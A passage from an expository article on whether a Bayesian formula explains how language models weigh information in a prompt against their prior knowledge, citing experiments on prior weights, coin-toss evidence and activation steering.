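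Earlier research found a direction in the network's activations that controls whether a model uses the prompt or its stored knowledge when the two conflict over a fact. Steering the activations along that direction failed on counting and acronyms, where accuracy was 9.5% and 3.9%, both below the original model's. If a single direction controlled the weight of the prompt in general, the one found with facts should have worked on these tasks too.

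### One weight per model?

The instruction not to rely on prior knowledge suggests adding a weight, *w*, to the prior term:

log-odds after the prompt = w × prior log-odds + evidence

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured *w*, the closest thing in the literature to a single number for how much a model's own answer counts once the prompt proposes another. A Bayesian reasoner has a *w* of 1. With a *w* of 0.4, prior odds of 100 to 1 would count as only about 6 to 1.

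They recorded the probabilities a model assigned to various answers to an arithmetic problem, then proposed one of the answers in the prompt and recorded the probabilities again. In all nine models tested this way, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model discounted its prior. The prior includes what the model can calculate as well as what it remembers.

The weight varied even within a single model. In Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.85 when a user proposed the answer and 0.44 when a software tool did. It also varied by task, from 0.64 on arithmetic to 0.17 on logic puzzles that required satisfying a list of conditions. The combination of model and task accounted for 49% to 80% of the variation in each part of the formula. Parameter count didn't determine the weight.

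The evidence term is no more stable. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured it with coin tosses, for which Bayes' theorem gives an exact answer. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a fair coin, but the next toss should change the first estimate much more. They therefore measured how many new tosses a model's current estimate is worth:

weight = number of new tosses × (effect of the old tosses / effect of the new ones)

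If a prompt reports 64 tosses, its weight should be 64, whether it lists every toss or gives only the totals. In nine open models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, a full list had a weight of 20 to 53 and a summary had a weight of 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The weight also changed when the question was reworded. In one model, a summary of 64 tosses had a weight of 9 with one question and 25 with another.

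Reasoning removed most of the difference between the list and the summary. When three of the open models wrote out the counts before answering, they gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. Because the coin is invented, these results don't measure how firmly a model holds a fact from training, but they show that the same model can give the same evidence different weights depending on how the prompt presents it.

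The coin experiment also limits what we can conclude about steering from the persona formula. In two 8-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues added a steering vector once, at the end of the list of tosses, and it changed the answer as intended. Sixteen new tosses then removed most of its effect, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. The persona experiments kept the vector in place throughout, and there it adds a constant to the log-odds.

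### Does the account still predict anything?

Earlier results are also evidence against a fixed weight, including the plateau that Kossen and colleagues found with flipped labels and the large effects of wording and task.

A defender of the Bayesian account can explain all of this. Ending a prompt about capitals with "Of course" may raise the prior odds of the true capital, and a different task may change what counts as evidence. Even the plateau can fit the persona formula. If α is 0.95, going from one example to 1,000 increases the total evidence by only 41%, which would look like a plateau in any prompt of ordinary length. The evidence still grows without limit as long as α is below 1, so enough examples must eventually outweigh the prior.

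Each of these replies is reasonable on its own, but if every new result gets its own prior and its own evidence strength, the formula can fit any outcome and is useful only for measurement. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses it this way. It starts from a model's forecast without evidence and records how far each new piece of evidence moves the log-odds. The model whose forecasts moved most, a Qwen3 model without reasoning, also gave the least accurate probabilities, so a large response to evidence isn't necessarily a good one.

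Researchers can test the account by estimating its parameters in some conditions and using them to predict results in others. Suppose that London's log-odds against Warsaw are −1 after one false sentence and +1.5 after two, and that ending the one-sentence prompt with "Of course" lowers the log-odds to −3. If "Of course" changes only the prior, the second sentence should still add 2.5, bringing the log-odds to −0.5 and giving London 38% of the probability shared by the two cities. A result far from that would show that "Of course" also changed the strength of the evidence.

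Kawada and Kellis ran a test of this kind with two messages that proposed answers to the same problem. Their formula treats the odds after the first message as the prior for the second. A *w* below 1 then discounts the first message too, so two messages that agree should have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. This happened in every model, and the shortfall grew with the strength of the first message, as predicted. The formula predicted the size of the shortfall only roughly. It was smaller than predicted in seven models and larger in two. Exact repetition departed further from the formula. The models largely ignored a second copy of the same message, whereas a second copy of the false capital had a large effect on some Pythia models.

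A formula can pass such tests even if the model is not a Bayesian reasoner. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data is irrelevant. If a model generates further data and then reads them, its predictions should stay the same on average, because the generated data contain no new information. The researchers found violations in some settings, especially when the generated sequences were long. The persona formula also departs from Bayesian learning, since a Bayesian learner would count each independent example in full instead of discounting the later ones.
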